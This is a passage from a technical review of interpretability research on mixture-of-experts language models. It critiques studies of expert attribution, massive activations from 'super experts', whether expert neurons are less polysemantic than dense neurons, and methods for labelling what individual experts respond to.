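I_i = log p(t | u + g_i E_i(x)) − log p(t | u)

Here u is the residual stream just before the MoE layer, and the model's unembedding converts each vector directly to probabilities. The measure accounts for competition between tokens, because raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. However, the experts' scores do not add up to the layer's score, and the measure leaves out later layers.

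### Can one expert replace the whole sum?

In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) argue that the expert with the highest gate weight accounts for most of the routed experts' effect on the residual stream. In DeepSeekMoE, they compared the stream after adding only that expert's output with the stream after adding the outputs of all six routed experts. The cosine similarity reached 0.95 in some layers, and the logit lens gave almost the same next-token predictions for both.

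The cosine similarity is weak evidence because both vectors contain the same residual stream. Suppose the stream has length 1, and two writes of length 0.2 are perpendicular to it and to each other. Adding each write to the stream separately gives two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.96, even though the writes have nothing in common. The logit lens comparison has the same problem. A fairer test would compare the top expert's write with the routed sum, leaving out the stream.

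Their perplexity test is better because it changes what the model computes. Using one routed expert instead of six raised perplexity by about 5%. But their plot shows normalised log perplexity, so if the 5% refers to the logarithm, perplexity rose by more. For example, a 5% rise in the logarithm from 2.5 to 2.625 is a 13% rise in perplexity.

Li, Wang and colleagues ran similar tests on factual questions in three models. They counted how often the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens.

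| Model | Experts kept | Answer in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5-MoE | Shared and top four routed (default) | 0.85 |
| Qwen 1.5-MoE | Shared and top routed | 0.82 |
| Qwen 1.5-MoE | Shared and second routed | 0.04 |
| Qwen 1.5-MoE | Shared only | 0.03 |
| Qwen 1.5-MoE | Top routed only | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Top two (default) | 0.90 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Top one | 0.86 |
| OLMoE | Three | 0.81 |
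| OLMoE | One | 0.15–0.19 |

One routed expert is nearly enough in Mixtral, and in Qwen 1.5-MoE if the shared expert also runs. DeepSeekMoE also has shared experts, but OLMoE has none. OLMoE selects eight small experts by default and does badly with only one, so the single-expert result doesn't hold for every MoE model.

Gate weights may explain part of the drop in OLMoE, since keeping one expert without rescaling its weight also shrinks the layer's update.

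Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that shared experts handle basic tasks, such as recognising entities, while routed experts refine the answer. The table shows that Qwen 1.5-MoE needs both kinds of expert, but not what each kind does. A cut this severe gives later layers inputs unlike those in training, so a score of zero may only mean that the model has stopped working.

On geographic questions, blocking the ten most important experts reduced a score based on the rank of the right answer by 43% in Qwen 1.5-MoE and 76% in OLMoE. The paper attributes Qwen's robustness to its greater depth and shared expert, but the models differ in other ways that could also explain it.

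### Normalisation after the sum

So far each write has gone into the stream unchanged. Gemma 4 instead applies a learned scale to each expert and then normalises the routed sum before adding it to the stream (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*). The size of each expert's contribution therefore depends on all the others.

In the first example, the routed sum is (−0.76, 0.37), with a root-mean-square size of 0.60. Dividing by that size turns the first expert's write from (0.14, 0.07) into (0.23, 0.12). Removing the second expert's write would reduce the size to 0.11 and increase the first expert's contribution to (1.26, 0.63), more than five times as large.

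Dividing each write by the size from the actual run still gives results that add up exactly, but they do not predict what happens when an expert is removed. Write lengths measured before the normalisation are also hard to compare between tokens, because each token has its own divisor.

### Jumps where the route changes

An MoE layer is a piecewise function. While the route stays the same, small changes in x produce small changes in the output. At the boundary between two routes, one expert replaces another and the output can jump.

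Suppose expert b replaces expert a. At the boundary their scores are equal, so in a model without selection biases they have the same gate weight g, and the other gate weights do not change. The jump is therefore

Δy = g (E_b(x) − E_a(x))

The outgoing expert has the lowest gate weight of those selected, which tends to keep the jump small, but that weight is not zero. If an expert with output (1, 2) replaces the second expert in the first example, the update changes by (1.2, 0.3), a jump of length 1.24, compared with 0.85 for the original update. With selection biases, the two experts can have different gate weights at the boundary, and the jump is g_b E_b(x) − g_a E_a(x) plus any effect of rescaling the weights.

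Jumps cause trouble for methods that use derivatives to estimate an expert's effect. If f(t) is a logit as the model moves gradually from its original state at t = 0 to an edited one at t = 1, the total change is

f(1) − f(0) = ∫ f′(t) dt + Σ (jumps)

Derivatives capture only the integral, and sampling them at more points does not recover the jumps.

Xu and colleagues measured the resulting error in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. They replaced selected experts in two or three layers with unselected ones and recorded how much the gap between two answers' logits changed. At least one later layer selected different experts after 91.5% of these edits in Qwen and 83.5% in Gemma. They then tried to predict the change in the logit gap from first and second derivatives at five points along the path.

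| Average, in logits | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | 0.108 | 0.401 |
| Prediction error, later layers free to re-route | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| Prediction error, later layers keep their experts | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |

The error almost disappeared when later layers kept their original experts. On a subset of the edits, using twenty points instead of five barely reduced it. So most of the error comes from later layers switching experts, which the derivatives miss.

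Keeping the route fixed also changes the effect under study. The average size of the effect fell by less than 10%, but individual cases changed more. The free and fixed results differed by an average of 0.058 logits in Qwen, about half the average effect, and 0.123 logits in Gemma, about a third.

Xu and colleagues' own method adds an estimate of the later expert changes. Compared with the five-point method, it cut the error by 60–63% in Qwen and 22–47% in Gemma. At present it takes more compute than running the edited model.

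### The experts behind massive activations

A few experts write far larger vectors to the residual stream than all the others. They produce massive activations, which *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes as a few extreme, nearly constant values in fixed dimensions of the stream, mostly at the first token or at delimiters. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy puts its surplus weight on the tokens with massive activations, which become attention sinks.

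Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, traced these values to what they call super experts. They recorded the largest entry in each expert's output before the gate weight scales it.

| Model | Super experts | Their largest output entries | Next largest expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 744, 540, 430 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat | 2 | 1,424, 462 | 112.5 |
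| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 1 | 5,600 | 302 |

The three experts that stand out in Qwen3-30B-A3B are in consecutive early layers, and each adds to the massive activation. The router gives them exceptionally high scores for the first token. The same three stood out on web text, mathematics and code, and they still did after post-training.

Skipping these three of the model's 6,144 experts removed the massive activations and raised perplexity from 8.7 to 59.9, while skipping three random experts raised it only to 8.71. Without the original three, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell from 90% to 42%. In thinking mode, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a harder maths competition, fell from 80% to zero.

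After the cut, attention to the first token fell by about 90% across the layers, so the whole model was working with disrupted attention. The three experts matter because much of the rest of the model depends on the values they write, and the result does not show that they store mathematical knowledge.

Super experts can also distort the measures described above. An average of g_i‖E_i(x)‖ over all tokens may be high because of the first token alone. The massive activation at that token also dominates the size used in normalisation, so a fixed-size approximation is least reliable there. Results for the first token are best reported separately, as Li, Zhang and colleagues did for their routing scores.

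Some models may not need super experts. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, massive activations do not form when attention has an explicit learned bias to absorb surplus attention. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists gpt-oss among the models with such a bias.

### What the summed stream reveals about each expert

Each neuron has one fixed output direction, so an expert's output lies in a subspace with no more dimensions than the expert has neurons. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, note that an expert in Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 704 neurons and writes to a stream of width 2,816. Its outputs can therefore span at most a quarter of the stream's dimensions. They have not measured how many the outputs actually span.

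An expert's outputs can span at most as many dimensions of the residual stream as the expert has neurons. This limit is 34% of the stream's width in GLM-4.5-Air, 38% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50% in OLMoE and 69% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In gpt-oss-20b, each expert has as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so there is no restriction.

Gemma adds up the outputs of eight experts for each token. Each output lies in a 704-dimensional subspace, so the eight subspaces total 5,632 dimensions, twice the 2,816 of the whole space. They must overlap, so the same sum can be split among the experts in infinitely many ways, even if the route is known. The same is true of all five models in the earlier table. If Gemma selected only one expert per token, the output would normally be enough to identify the expert, because two 704-dimensional subspaces in general position meet only at zero in a 2,816-dimensional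 space.

For example, suppose a residual stream has width 2 and three experts have one neuron each, with output directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If only the first two experts ran, an update of (2, 2) must be 2 times the first direction plus 2 times the second. If all three ran, the same update could also have come entirely from the third expert, or from many mixtures of the three.

A probe on the summed stream can therefore show that a concept is present, but not which expert wrote it. The concept may even come from an earlier layer, since the stream also contains every earlier update. A sparse dictionary trained on the sum has the same limitation, so Bistras and Johnson train a separate dictionary for each expert. Massive activations are a partial exception, because their size and position point to a few known experts.

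Anyone who has the layer's input x and the model's weights can still recover each expert's write by rerunning the router and the selected experts. To attribute an update to particular experts, a researcher therefore needs to save either the individual writes or the exact input.

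## Are expert neurons easier to interpret than dense neurons?

A researcher who has saved an MoE layer's input can also recompute the neuron activations inside each selected expert. Several papers argue that these neurons are less polysemantic than those of a dense model. If so, researchers could interpret many of them directly and would depend less on sparse autoencoders.

### Why routing might reduce superposition

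A dense layer computes every neuron for every token. Most features are rare, so a neuron reserved for one of them would be inactive on most tokens but use as much compute as any other. A dense model therefore benefits from sharing neurons among several rare features. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, argue that routing removes much of this benefit. A neuron in an MoE layer uses no compute on tokens that don't reach its expert, so the model can reserve neurons for rare features while wasting less compute.

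They also argue that routing limits interference. If the router sends each input to a single expert, features stored in different experts are never active on the same input. Each feature then competes for room only with other features in its own expert.

Both arguments assume that the router sorts tokens by the features they contain. A dense layer in Qwen3-4B has 9,728 neurons, while an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768. If the router sent each expert a random mix of tokens, those 768 neurons would have to represent the same variety of features as the whole dense layer, and superposition would probably get worse. The router need not sort by topic, however. Lasy and colleagues propose that each expert handles a collection of unrelated, fine-grained features, which would still be fewer than a dense layer has to represent.

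### Evidence from toy models

Chaudhari and colleagues tested the idea on small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Each input is a list of n features. A feature is usually zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. An expert compresses the list to m numbers, fewer than n, and reconstructs it:

h = W x, then x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W is the expert's direction for feature i, and two features interfere if their columns are not perpendicular. The layer multiplies each selected expert's reconstruction by its gate weight and adds the results.

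In the main comparison, every model had 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions in total. The dense model used all 20 together. The MoE models split them into 4 experts with five dimensions each, 10 experts with two, or 20 experts with one. The measure of superposition was the number of features per dimension:

(1/k) Σ p_e ‖W^e‖² / m

Here ‖W^e‖² is the sum of the squared entries of expert e's matrix. A fully represented feature adds about 1 to this sum. The dense model had the most features per dimension, and models with more experts had fewer.

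The dense model had the lowest reconstruction error at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. It represented more features than it had dimensions, while the MoE models tended to represent only about one per dimension. The MoE models' representations were therefore cleaner partly because they contained fewer features.

The trend among the three MoE models is less certain than their difference from the dense model, because the paper gives two incompatible definitions of p_e. One is the probability that the layer uses expert e, which sums to k across the experts, where k is the number selected. The other is the expert's average gate weight, which sums to one. The 4-, 10- and 20-expert models select 1, 2 and 5 experts respectively. Under the second definition, dividing by k would therefore halve the result for the 10-expert model and cut it to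 a fifth for the 20-expert model, whatever the experts had learned. The comparison between the 4-expert model and the dense model isn't affected, because k is 1.

All three MoE models had a routing sparsity of 0.2 to 0.25, so this trend concerns the number of experts, not the sparsity of the routing. Smaller experiments varied the sparsity by selecting one expert out of one, two or three, and experts in the sparser models generally showed less superposition.

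Even in the toy setting, routing did not eliminate superposition. In a larger set of models with ten dimensions per expert and a standard random initialisation, 461 of 1,000 experts had no feature free of interference, and another 387 had just one. Starting each router row on a chosen group of features reduced the 461 to 335.

Finally, the toy model describes feature directions, not individual neurons. Rotating h changes every entry of h but leaves WᵀW, and therefore the reconstruction, unchanged. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). They are perpendicular, so there is no superposition, but both neurons respond to both features. Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge the distinction and use "monosemantic" to mean free of superposition. The toy model also leaves out the nonlinear function that real experts apply to each neuron separately, which encourages features to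 line up with neurons during training.

### Probing twelve language models

Herbst and colleagues looked for the effect in six MoE models and six dense ones. They ran their k-sparse probes on the hidden activations h, choosing neurons by this score:

a_j = |E[h_j | y = 1] − E[h_j | y = 0]|

E denotes an average, and y is 1 for tokens with the concept and 0 for all other tokens. Each probe is a logistic regression on the k highest-scoring neurons, with k = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64.

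The researchers tested 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 kinds of LaTeX element, 20 kinds of code element and 10 surface properties of text, such as containing a digit. Each concept had 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples. They used three quarters of the tokens for training and the rest for testing. For each concept and each k, they trained a probe on every dense layer and on every expert in every MoE layer, then kept the best result.

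They measured performance by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted positives that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the probe finds). In all six pairs of models, which they matched roughly by active parameters, the MoE model scored higher. The advantage held in all four categories and for nearly every concept. The gap was largest at k = 1, where MoE experts were often already close to their best score. The paper plots these results without a table of values, and the average scores for both kinds of model lie between roughly 0.8 and 1.0 in the plots.

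MoE models store more parameters than dense models with the same active count, which could explain the gap. Herbst and colleagues therefore compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model of about the same total size. OLMoE still did better, although OLMo-7B uses about seven times as many parameters per token. This is good evidence that total size doesn't explain the gap. However, the comparison doesn't control for the number of neurons, which is 1,048,576 in OLMoE and 352,256 in OLMo-7B. Differences in training could matter too. A cleaner test would compare a dense and an MoE model trained on the same data, like the pair that Muennighoff and colleagues used to compare training speed.

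Models with sparser routing also scored higher. Mixtral, which selects a quarter of its experts, had the lowest scores of the MoE models, and models that select about 6% had the highest. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons more monosemantic, though they do not claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

### Problems with the comparison

The dense probes used all 5,000 tokens, but each MoE probe used only those that the router sent to its expert. If Qwen3-30B-A3B spread tokens evenly, each expert would get about 312, including about 78 for testing. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already coarsely filtered the tokens.

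The filter can make a probe look good even if no neuron is informative. The paper does not describe rebalancing the positive and negative examples after routing. Suppose an expert specialises in LaTeX and receives 300 of the 2,500 LaTeX tokens but only 12 of the 2,500 others. A probe that labels everything as LaTeX then has a precision of 0.96, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.98. On the original balanced data, the same probe would have an F1 score of 0.67. Picking the best expert for each concept favours experts with this kind of imbalance.

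The expert in this example also receives only 12% of the LaTeX tokens, so other experts have to detect the rest, whereas a dense neuron is tested on all of them. Herbst and colleagues counted how many experts in a layer had probes scoring within 95% of the best one, and their plots for Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE extend to about 40 experts. Some concepts can therefore be read from many experts, rather than each having a single neuron.

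Filtering is still reasonable in one sense, because how a neuron would respond to Korean hardly matters if the router never sends Korean text to its expert. But then the neuron is easy to interpret only in combination with the router, and a fair score should also count the positive tokens that the router sent elsewhere.

A second problem is that the best probe is chosen from many more candidates in the mixture-of-experts model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 × 128 = 6,144 experts, while the dense Qwen3-4B has 36 layers. The paper describes no separate data for choosing the best expert, so it appears to report the same test score it used to make the choice. The highest of many noisy scores usually overstates how good the probe is, because chance tends to have raised it.

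To see how large this bias could be, suppose every probe in both models has a true accuracy of 85%. An expert probe scored on 78 test tokens would typically be off by about four percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of 6,144 expert probes would typically score about 97%. The best of 36 dense probes, each scored on 1,250 test tokens, would score about 87%, so two equally good models would seem to be ten points apart.

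The true bias is probably smaller, since the same tokens pass through every layer and the errors are not independent. Some experts are also genuinely better than others. But the bias shrinks as true scores approach 100%, so it should be largest at k = 1, where probes are weakest and the measured gap is also largest.

The way the probes choose neurons adds to the problem. The score a_j ignores how much a neuron's activation varies, so it can rank a large, noisy neuron above a small, reliable one. Suppose neuron A averages 10 on positive tokens and 8 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of 10, while neuron B averages 1 on positive tokens and 0 on negative ones and hardly varies. The score selects A, although B is a far better classifier. At k = 1, the probes make 36 selections in Qwen3-4B and 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so there are far more chances to avoid a bad choice in the second model.

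The search also makes the trend with routing sparsity harder to interpret. The table shows the number of probes per concept at each k, and the number of test tokens per probe under uniform routing, for the four MoE models without shared experts.

| Model | Routing sparsity | Probes per concept | Test tokens per probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 312 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.125 | 768 | 156 |
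| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0625 | 6,144 | 78 |

Sparser routing comes with more probes and smaller test sets. Both increase the selection bias, so selection alone would make sparser models look more monosemantic. Mixtral was also the only model run at 8-bit precision.

A high score at k = 1 also doesn't prove that a neuron responds to a single concept, in either kind of model. The negative examples for LaTeX fractions are other tokens from scientific papers, so a neuron that responds to both fractions and Korean could get a perfect score.

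The advantage is consistent across models and concepts, so some of it may well remain under better controls, but its size is unknown. Choosing experts on one set of tokens and scoring them on another would remove the selection bias. A useful baseline would split each dense layer into random blocks of 768 neurons, give each block a random 6% of the tokens, and search the blocks in the same way.

### Architectures designed for readable neurons

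Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, treat an MoE layer as one very wide feed-forward layer. They multiply each expert's neuron activations by its gate weight and join the results into one vector, with zeros for the experts that did not run. Applying all the experts' output matrices to this vector gives the layer's usual output. Every neuron then has a value for every token, which avoids the filtering problem.

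They trained small models on chess games, where the true state of the board is known. Their coverage score takes each property of the board, finds the neuron that best predicts it, and averages those F1 scores. The reconstruction score measures how well the neurons recover the board. All the models in this table have about the same number of active parameters:

| Chess model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
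|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Monet, two versions | 0.312, 0.283 | 0.528, 0.482 |
| Standard MoE | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Standard MoE with ReLU experts | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The standard MoE beats the dense model here without filtering tokens. However, it has 16,384 neurons per layer to the dense model's 4,096, so the coverage score is again based on the best neurons from a larger pool. In a separate set of runs by Yang and colleagues, a dense model with 8,192 neurons reached a coverage of 0.53. The two sets of runs may not be directly comparable, but this suggests that width explains much of the MoE advantage. Having more neurons for the same compute is a real benefit of MoE, but it is different from routing making each neuron cleaner.

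MoE-X, their own design, changes the standard MoE in two ways. Its experts use ReLU, which sets many neurons to exactly zero, whereas GELU, a smoother function, almost never does. The average number of non-zero neurons per token fell from about 4,091 to about 166. MoE-X also has an unusual router, which picks the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. Running every expert to count them would defeat the purpose of an MoE, so the router estimates the number from each expert's weights:

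active neurons in expert j ≈ D Φ(μ_j / σ_j)

Here D is the number of neurons in the expert, and μ_j and σ_j are the estimated mean and standard deviation of neuron j's input for the current token. Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ(μ_j / σ_j) is the estimated chance that neuron j is active. The estimate is not linear in x, so the split into router-visible and router-blind parts doesn't apply to this router.

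Most of the gain over the standard MoE comes from ReLU, not the new router. ReLU alone raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829, while the router alone raised it only to 0.740 and slightly lowered coverage. ReLU lowered both reconstruction and coverage in the dense model, so its benefit seems to depend on the rest of the architecture.

MoE-X performed only slightly worse than a standard MoE. On web text, its small version had a perplexity of 19.42, compared with 18.36 for the standard MoE and 22.83 for GPT-2. Both MoE models have an advantage over GPT-2 in this comparison because they use 180 million parameters per token, while GPT-2 uses 124 million. In a test with automatically written descriptions of 1,000 random neurons, small MoE-X roughly matched an SAE trained on GPT-2, and a larger MoE-X did better.

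Monet, an architecture by Park and colleagues, uses a very large number of small experts and is designed to make each one monosemantic. It scored below the ordinary dense model in the chess test. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because Monet builds its gate scores from shared components, so its experts cannot operate independently. But their result comes from a competing project, and the test scored neurons, whereas the units meant to be interpretable in Monet are its experts.

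*Interpretable by Construction*, a progress report on a LessWrong project that builds on Monet, gives a cautious account of models in which each expert is roughly a single neuron. Groups of experts have come to specialise in areas such as code and biomedical text, but the project has not yet shown that individual experts are monosemantic. All the models trained so far have under a billion parameters.

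A commenter on the report explains how sparse units can still be hard to interpret. If two experts often run together, the model could use the first alone for "dog", the second alone for "cat" and both for "bird". Each expert would then contribute to two meanings, even though few experts are active. The author plans to check whether pairs of experts run together more often than chance would predict. The results would need careful interpretation, because monosemantic experts for "code" and "bracket" would also often run together.

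### Does the residual stream become cleaner too?

Even if each expert neuron stood for a single concept, the residual stream could still be hard to interpret, because all the experts write into the same space. Each MoE layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 neurons for every dimension of the stream. A dense layer with as many neurons as the MoE layer activates per token would have three. If every neuron in both layers stood for a different concept, the MoE layer's output directions would have to overlap much more than the dense layer's.

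Only a sixteenth of those neurons write to the residual stream for any one token, so the overlap need not cause more interference on that token. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether the stream will be cleaner. The probes of Herbst and colleagues don't test this, since they read neurons before the experts write to the stream.

*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to the question. In its architecture, MoWE, each expert reads the whole input but can write to only one coordinate of the residual stream, and no two experts in the same layer can write to the same coordinate. The final model has 768 coordinates and 768 experts per layer, and selects 38 experts for each token.

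One study compared MoWE with a dense model and a standard MoE after training on 10 billion tokens. It measured readability by having a language model describe what each coordinate of the feed-forward update responds to, then try to match its description to new passages. The score is corrected for descriptions that fit other coordinates just as well.

| | Dense | MoWE | Standard MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
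| Cross-entropy loss | 2.452 | 2.417 | 2.22 |
| Readability of coordinates | 0.375 | 0.523 | 0.268 |
| Total parameters | 103.5M | 274.2M | 363.7M |
| Multiply–accumulate operations per token | 133.2M | 133.4M | 137.8M |

MoWE is much easier to interpret, but it keeps only about 15% of the standard MoE's improvement in loss over the dense model. The standard MoE has more parameters and uses 3.3% more compute, which may explain some of the difference, but a large part of it probably comes from restricting each expert to one coordinate.

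The standard MoE's coordinates were less readable than the dense model's. Its neurons could still be easier to interpret than the dense model's, because each coordinate of the update mixes contributions from many neurons. The scores also come from only one trained model of each type. Individual coordinates are not a natural unit in a standard transformer, since a concept can have a clean direction in the stream that is spread over hundreds of them.

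An SAE can find such directions. Mankash and colleagues trained SAEs on the same updates and obtained readability scores of 0.489 for the dense model and 0.556 for MoWE. The dense model's score rose far more than MoWE's, so much of its apparent disadvantage came from the choice of coordinates. The same test on a standard MoE would show whether its updates are really harder to interpret or just poorly aligned with the coordinates. Crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained on two models at once, can also compare dense and MoE representations.

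MoWE's separation also holds only within one layer's update. The residual stream sums the updates from 19 layers, and attention can write to any coordinate. A coordinate that is easy to interpret in one update may therefore carry several unrelated contributions in the stream.

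## What experts and sequences of experts respond to

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, which together contain about 4.7 million neurons. If each expert had a recognisable function, a few thousand labels could describe most of the model's feed-forward computation. Researchers disagree about whether they do. Herbst and colleagues find that most experts can be described well in a short phrase, while Lasy and colleagues find that each expert serves a mix of unrelated purposes. Ye and colleagues argue that the coherent unit is the sequence of experts a token passes through. These groups measured different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to.

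### Labels from an expert's strongest writes

Herbst and colleagues took one random 32-token passage from each document in a large text collection until they had two million tokens. For each expert, they ranked the passages by the expert's longest single write and kept the top 40. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read 20 of these passages and the vocabulary tokens that the logit lens gave for the strongest writes, then wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. To score the label, the same model judged whether it fitted ten of the remaining passages and ten passages from other experts in the same layer.

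The researchers labelled over a thousand experts, covering every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9.

Many of the labels are very specific. In OLMoE, one expert in layer 1 responds to chemical and biological suffixes such as "-amine", one in layer 4 responds to patents and legal citations, and one in layer 15 closes brackets in LaTeX formulas. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert in layer 44 handles the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are fine-grained task specialists. They argue that the LaTeX expert performs one operation that LaTeX requires, rather than representing LaTeX as a subject.

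Their trigger–target test, described earlier, gives the labels some support, but it cannot show that the model needs the expert for the labelled task.

A bigger problem is that the labels describe only the strongest writes. The 40 passages come from a pool of about 62,500. An OLMoE expert with an average load processes an eighth of all tokens, or about 250,000 in this sample. One expert in layer 14 has a label about the mechanics of role-playing games, which surely make up far less than an eighth of the text. Unless its load is unusually light, this expert must either do other things on most of its tokens or write very little on them.

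A high score also doesn't guarantee that the label is right. An expert in layer 9 scored 0.88 with a label about names and places from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African ones. But it was also strongly active on the website name "GuruFocus". After examining it more closely, Herbst and colleagues concluded that it detects recurring letter patterns inside names.

Other labels were too narrow. One expert was labeled as predicting verbs of achievement after words such as "to" and "can", but it predicts all kinds of verbs there. The scorer accepted only one of the ten right passages and none of the wrong ones, which gives an F1 score of 0.18.

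### What an expert receives and what it promotes

Herbst and colleagues also measured specialisation without using labels. They grouped the vocabulary into clusters by applying k-means to the unembedding vectors, then compared each expert's mix of clusters with the average for its layer:

S_i = ½ D(P_i ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), with M = ½ (P_i + Q)

P_i is the share of expert i's tokens in each cluster, and Q is the layer average. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The score is 0 if the expert matches the layer average and 1 if the two have no clusters in common. An expert that used only one of ten clusters, in a layer that used all ten equally, would score 0.76.

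Each expert gets one score based on the tokens the router sends to it and another based on the tokens its output promotes under the logit lens. Three OLMoE experts show how much the two scores can differ. Each cell gives the score with 10 clusters and then with 5,000.

| Expert | Tokens received | Tokens promoted |
|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets, layer 15 | 0.012, 0.065 | 0.049, 0.349 |
| Role-playing games, layer 14 | 0.028, 0.102 | 0.106, 0.417 |
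| Letter patterns in names, layer 9 | 0.112, 0.176 | 0.033, 0.130 |

The role-playing expert mostly receives common words such as "and", "of" and "into", but promotes words such as "raid" and "dungeon". The names expert receives an unusual mix of tokens and promotes a fairly ordinary one. A description would have to cover both inputs and outputs to capture what is distinctive about both experts.

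The router can be selective even when the score for tokens received is low. Attention adds context to the stream before the router reads it, so the "and" in a game manual has a different vector from the "and" in a recipe, but the score counts them as the same token.

In OLMoE's late layers, the scores for promoted tokens rise sharply, most of all with 5,000 clusters. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that these experts perform precise tasks rather than cover broad domains. However, part of the pattern is built into the measure, because splitting a cluster can raise this kind of divergence but never lower it. The low scores with ten clusters are more informative, but those clusters don't necessarily correspond to subjects. The paper's one example is a cluster of word stems, including "analys", "synth" and "walked". An expert that specialised in biology might well score low on such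 clusters.

### Experts as collections of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert must handle several fine-grained topics or constructions, because text contains far more of them than a layer has experts. An expert whose topics are related specialises in a domain such as medicine, while one whose topics are unrelated is polysemantic in the same way that a neuron can be. They call this superposed specialisation and give two reasons to expect it.

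One reason is that features that seldom occur together can share an expert's weights without interfering with each other. One of the labelled experts responds both to C preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices. Hardly any token involves both, so the expert could use the same neurons for each. Diseases and medical procedures often appear together, so an expert that handled both would have to represent them separately.

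The other reason, described earlier, is that load balancing with small batches can spread a single topic over many experts. This explanation is doubtful for OLMoE because, as Lasy and colleagues note, it trained on batches of four million tokens, which must have covered many topics. The explanation would still work if each machine balanced only its own small share of the batch.

To test the idea, they used sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream. For each expert, they took the 20 SAE features that did most to get it selected and had a language model describe each feature. They then sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. The 20 features fell into 11.3 different clusters on average in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Twenty features assigned at random to 50 equal clusters would occupy about

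50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) = 16.6

A pure domain expert, they argue, would occupy just one cluster. They conclude that experts are highly polysemantic.

One cluster per expert is too strict a standard, though, because the average expert in both models processes 12.5% of tokens. If the 50 clusters were equally common in text, an expert that processed every token from its own clusters and no others would still cover about six clusters. The measured values are roughly halfway between six and 16.6, so the experts are broad but clearly more coherent than chance.

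The result also doesn't support the interference argument. If the router kept related features apart, an expert's features should fall into more clusters than randomly chosen features do, but they fall into fewer. Features with similar descriptions might not be the ones that occur together, though that would need checking.

A second test used 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, a text collection whose parts include GitHub, ArXiv and PubMed. For every expert in three layers of gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues calculated

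preference = p(source | expert) / p(source)

A preference of 1 means the expert receives text from that source at the same rate as the whole layer. For an expert with an average load, the maximum is 8, which would mean it processes every token from the source. Most preferences were close to 1, although some experts had clear peaks on sources such as GitHub or ArXiv. If experts specialised by source, most preferences would be near zero and a few would be several times the average. The result is evidence against experts specialising in broad kinds of document, but it doesn't rule out specialisation in domains that cut across these sources, as Lasy and colleagues acknowledge.

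### Explaining routing decisions

RouterInterp, the method that Lasy and colleagues propose, writes a description of each expert from its SAE features. It starts with the routing margin

m_i = s_i − τ_i

where s_i is expert i's router score and τ_i is the k-th highest score among the other experts. The layer selects expert i when the margin is positive. Feature f changes the margin by approximately

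c_if = z_f d_f · ∇m_i

where z_f is the feature's activation, d_f is its direction in the decoder and ∇m_i is the gradient of the margin. RouterInterp keeps the 45 features that push hardest for the expert on tokens it receives, compared with tokens it doesn't. No feature can belong to two experts.

For each feature, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5) then reads passages where the feature is active, including some where the expert runs and some where it doesn't. From these it writes a single description of the expert. The description of one expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b lists words for injuries such as "bruised", structured technical writing, the endings of brand names, and electronic components.

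GPT-5.6 Luna scored each description on 15 passages where the expert ran and 85 where it did not. The table gives the average F1 scores. Lasy and colleagues report the intermediate methods only for gpt-oss-20b.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| List of frequent token pairs | 0.31 | – |
| Description based on frequent tokens | 0.35 | – |
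| Description based on frequent token pairs | 0.42 | – |
| Description based on passages with the highest gate weights | 0.42 | – |
| Description based on the strongest writes (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
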